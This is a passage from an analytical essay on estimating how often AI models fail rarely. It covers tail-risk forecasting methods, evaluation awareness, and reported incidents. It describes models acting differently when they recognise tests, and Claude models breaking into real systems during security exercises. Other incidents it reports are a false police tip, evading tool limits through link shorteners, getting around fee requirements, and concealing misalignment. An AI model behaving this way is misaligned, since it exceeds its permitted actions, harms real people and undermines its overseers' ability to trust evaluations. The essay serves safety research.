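Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the method on real messages marked as toxic in WildChat, the public collection of conversations. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest message was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse cases it was about 60 times too low, although the deployment set had only about eight times as many prompts as the test set. Such errors could occur if the test set lacked some kinds of message or if the pattern was curved.

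They propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, used the test set to forecast the model's behaviour on the deployment set, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast error. They tried this on models that were given a secret password and told never to reveal it. About 0.3% of the prompts were optimised attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none. Training cut the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold and made the worst leaks far less likely.

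This approach could make a model fail more often, because a model that always fails is also predictable. In one version without a safeguard, the forecasts improved but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. In the main version, training can therefore adjust a score only when this would lower the risk. The experiments used models of at most eight billion parameters. The training also needs examples of the rare prompts, so it can't prepare a model for kinds of prompts that nobody has collected.

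*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* describes another method, which searches for rare failures while tracking how rare they are. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start with a random set of prompts and keep those that produce the most extreme responses, say the top tenth. They make small random changes to these prompts to create new ones whose responses are at least as extreme, keep the top tenth again, and repeat. After three rounds, the remaining prompts represent about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, of the original distribution. Multiplying the shares in this way gives the probability of a severe response without testing thousands of ordinary prompts.

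They applied this to ten models with downloadable weights and to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sometimes with as few as 200 evaluations. The failures were answers that were far too long and, for the downloadable models, answers that repeated themselves. Both are easy to score by computer, but deception is much harder to score that way.

The probabilities also refer to an artificial set of prompts. The method turns random numbers into strings of text using a separate language model's vocabulary, and changing that model changes the probabilities. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as comparisons of models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often users will see the failures.

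### When a model recognises a test

To apply a test result to real use, the assessor must treat test responses and real responses as exchangeable, meaning that learning a response came from a test should not change the probability that it was a failure. This assumption does not hold if the model can recognise tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves differently in them.

Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate r when it does not suspect a test and never misbehaves when it does. If it recognises a share w of the tests, the measured rate will be r(1 − w). With w = 0.9, that is a tenth of r. If 1,000 tests found no misbehaviour, only about 100 of them would have gone unrecognised, so the 95% upper limit on r would be 3% instead of 0.3%. Adding more tests of the same kind would reduce the statistical uncertainty but would not correct the underestimate.

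Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on three extreme scenarios, including one about attempted murder, but did not publish the full results. According to the company's October 2025 explanation, which Willison quotes, the model had often written that it seemed to be in a test, and Anthropic suspected that it also recognised tests without saying so. The company therefore did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations of that kind.

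The Indian brokerage Upstox reported that suspecting a test had a "moderate effect" on the behaviour of the later Claude Opus 4.6, generally making it more compliant with safety expectations. Anthropic did not think this had kept the company from learning about important problems, because it also used better tests, examined the model's internal activity and watched its behaviour in pilot deployments. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

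One remedy is to build tests from real requests. In OpenAI's deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues found that models judged replayed conversations to be tests about as rarely as they judged real ones to be, and much less often than traditional evaluations. This largely restores exchangeability between tests and deployment for ordinary chat. But a random sample of real requests seldom contains an opportunity for a severe failure, and even 700,000 replies without a failure can't rule out failure rates below about four per million. Handwritten scenarios can provide many such opportunities, but models recognise them as tests most easily.

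A model can also make the opposite mistake and take a real situation for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that in one case Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. Good behaviour in obvious tests or ordinary use would not have predicted these incidents, because the harm came from confusing the two.

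### Failures that nobody notices

A lack of reported failures supports a low failure rate only if people would have reported any failures that occurred. If people notice and report only a share d of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after n requests rises from 3/n to 3/(dn). With d at 1%, the limit after three billion requests without a reported failure is one in 10 million instead of one in a billion.

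The time it takes to notice a failure also matters. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. If every failure took 81 days to discover, a version used for four weeks would have no known failures by the end of that period, whatever its true failure rate.

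The model had been generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description", although the page contained no description.

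Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts this and similar cases into four groups. Models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around token or fee requirements for accessing data, and used link-shortening services to evade a web tool's limits. In most cases the model could not complete its task as given and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. It suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

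These cases are examples, and an assessor can't calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many tasks gave a model the opportunity to do such things and how many failures the search missed. Both numbers are hard to get, as the four security incidents show. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while preparing transcripts to share with METR, it discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

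Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about eight per billion, but that figure is nearly meaningless because all four happened in security exercises from one supplier. Most of the other transcripts offered no comparable opportunity for an incident.

The failure rate can be very high in some circumstances. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a security exercise with internet access and without the safeguards that Anthropic normally adds. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The two figures differ by a factor of more than 20 million, although they use different definitions of failure, so the ratio has no precise meaning. A forecast that ignored which situations a model would face could be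 wrong by a similar amount.

### Severe failures with no record

Nobody has a failure rate for the most severe outcomes, such as a model secretly sabotaging safety research or running copies of itself outside its developer's control. In its August report, Anthropic nevertheless judges that its models pose a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

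The LessWrong essay *making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains the structure of Anthropic's argument about misalignment risk. Anthropic considers eight ways in which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. It classifies misalignment by whether it has been observed or may have gone unnoticed, and by whether it appears almost everywhere or only in certain situations. Part of the argument applies the population view to a handful of model versions. Anthropic trained earlier models in similar ways and saw no severe, widespread misalignment, so it expects none in the newer ones.

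Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. A model's ability to hide misalignment matters much more than the length of its record. Suppose an assessor starts with a 10% probability that a model is severely misaligned. If a misaligned model had only a 1% chance of hiding it, a record without any sign of misalignment would lower the probability to about 0.1%. If it had a 90% chance, the same record would lower the probability only to about 9%.

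METR's researchers examined the argument independently in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

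They expect low risk because, they argue, the models probably can't take a step that a catastrophe would require. This argument doesn't use a failure rate, which would divide failures by exposure. Similarly, a reactor without fuel can't melt down. Ten years without fuel or a meltdown would be no evidence that its cooling system works, and those years should not count in the system's favour once someone loads the fuel.

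The probability of a catastrophe is roughly the probability that a model is dangerously misaligned multiplied by the probability that such a model could succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that these are 5% and 0.1%, which makes the risk one in 20,000. If a successor is equally likely to be misaligned but has a 20% chance of succeeding, the risk is one in 100, or 200 times higher, even though training has become no worse. The earlier model's failure-free record therefore can't set an upper limit on the successor's risk.

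A more capable successor might also be better at hiding misalignment, which would make a record without warning signs weaker evidence just as the possible harm grew. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem in its report, warning that its models may already be better at concealment than it believes, and that relevant abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models get larger.

Limited capability is an example of the strong starting belief that Littlewood and Strigini thought an assessor would need. It can justify far more confidence than any feasible test, provided that someone has measured the capability well and the model did not deliberately underperform. But assessors have to justify the belief again for each version, and they may not be able to do so for long. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later,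 METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Once limited capability no longer rules out a catastrophe, a developer will need direct evidence that its safeguards work against a model that could cause one.
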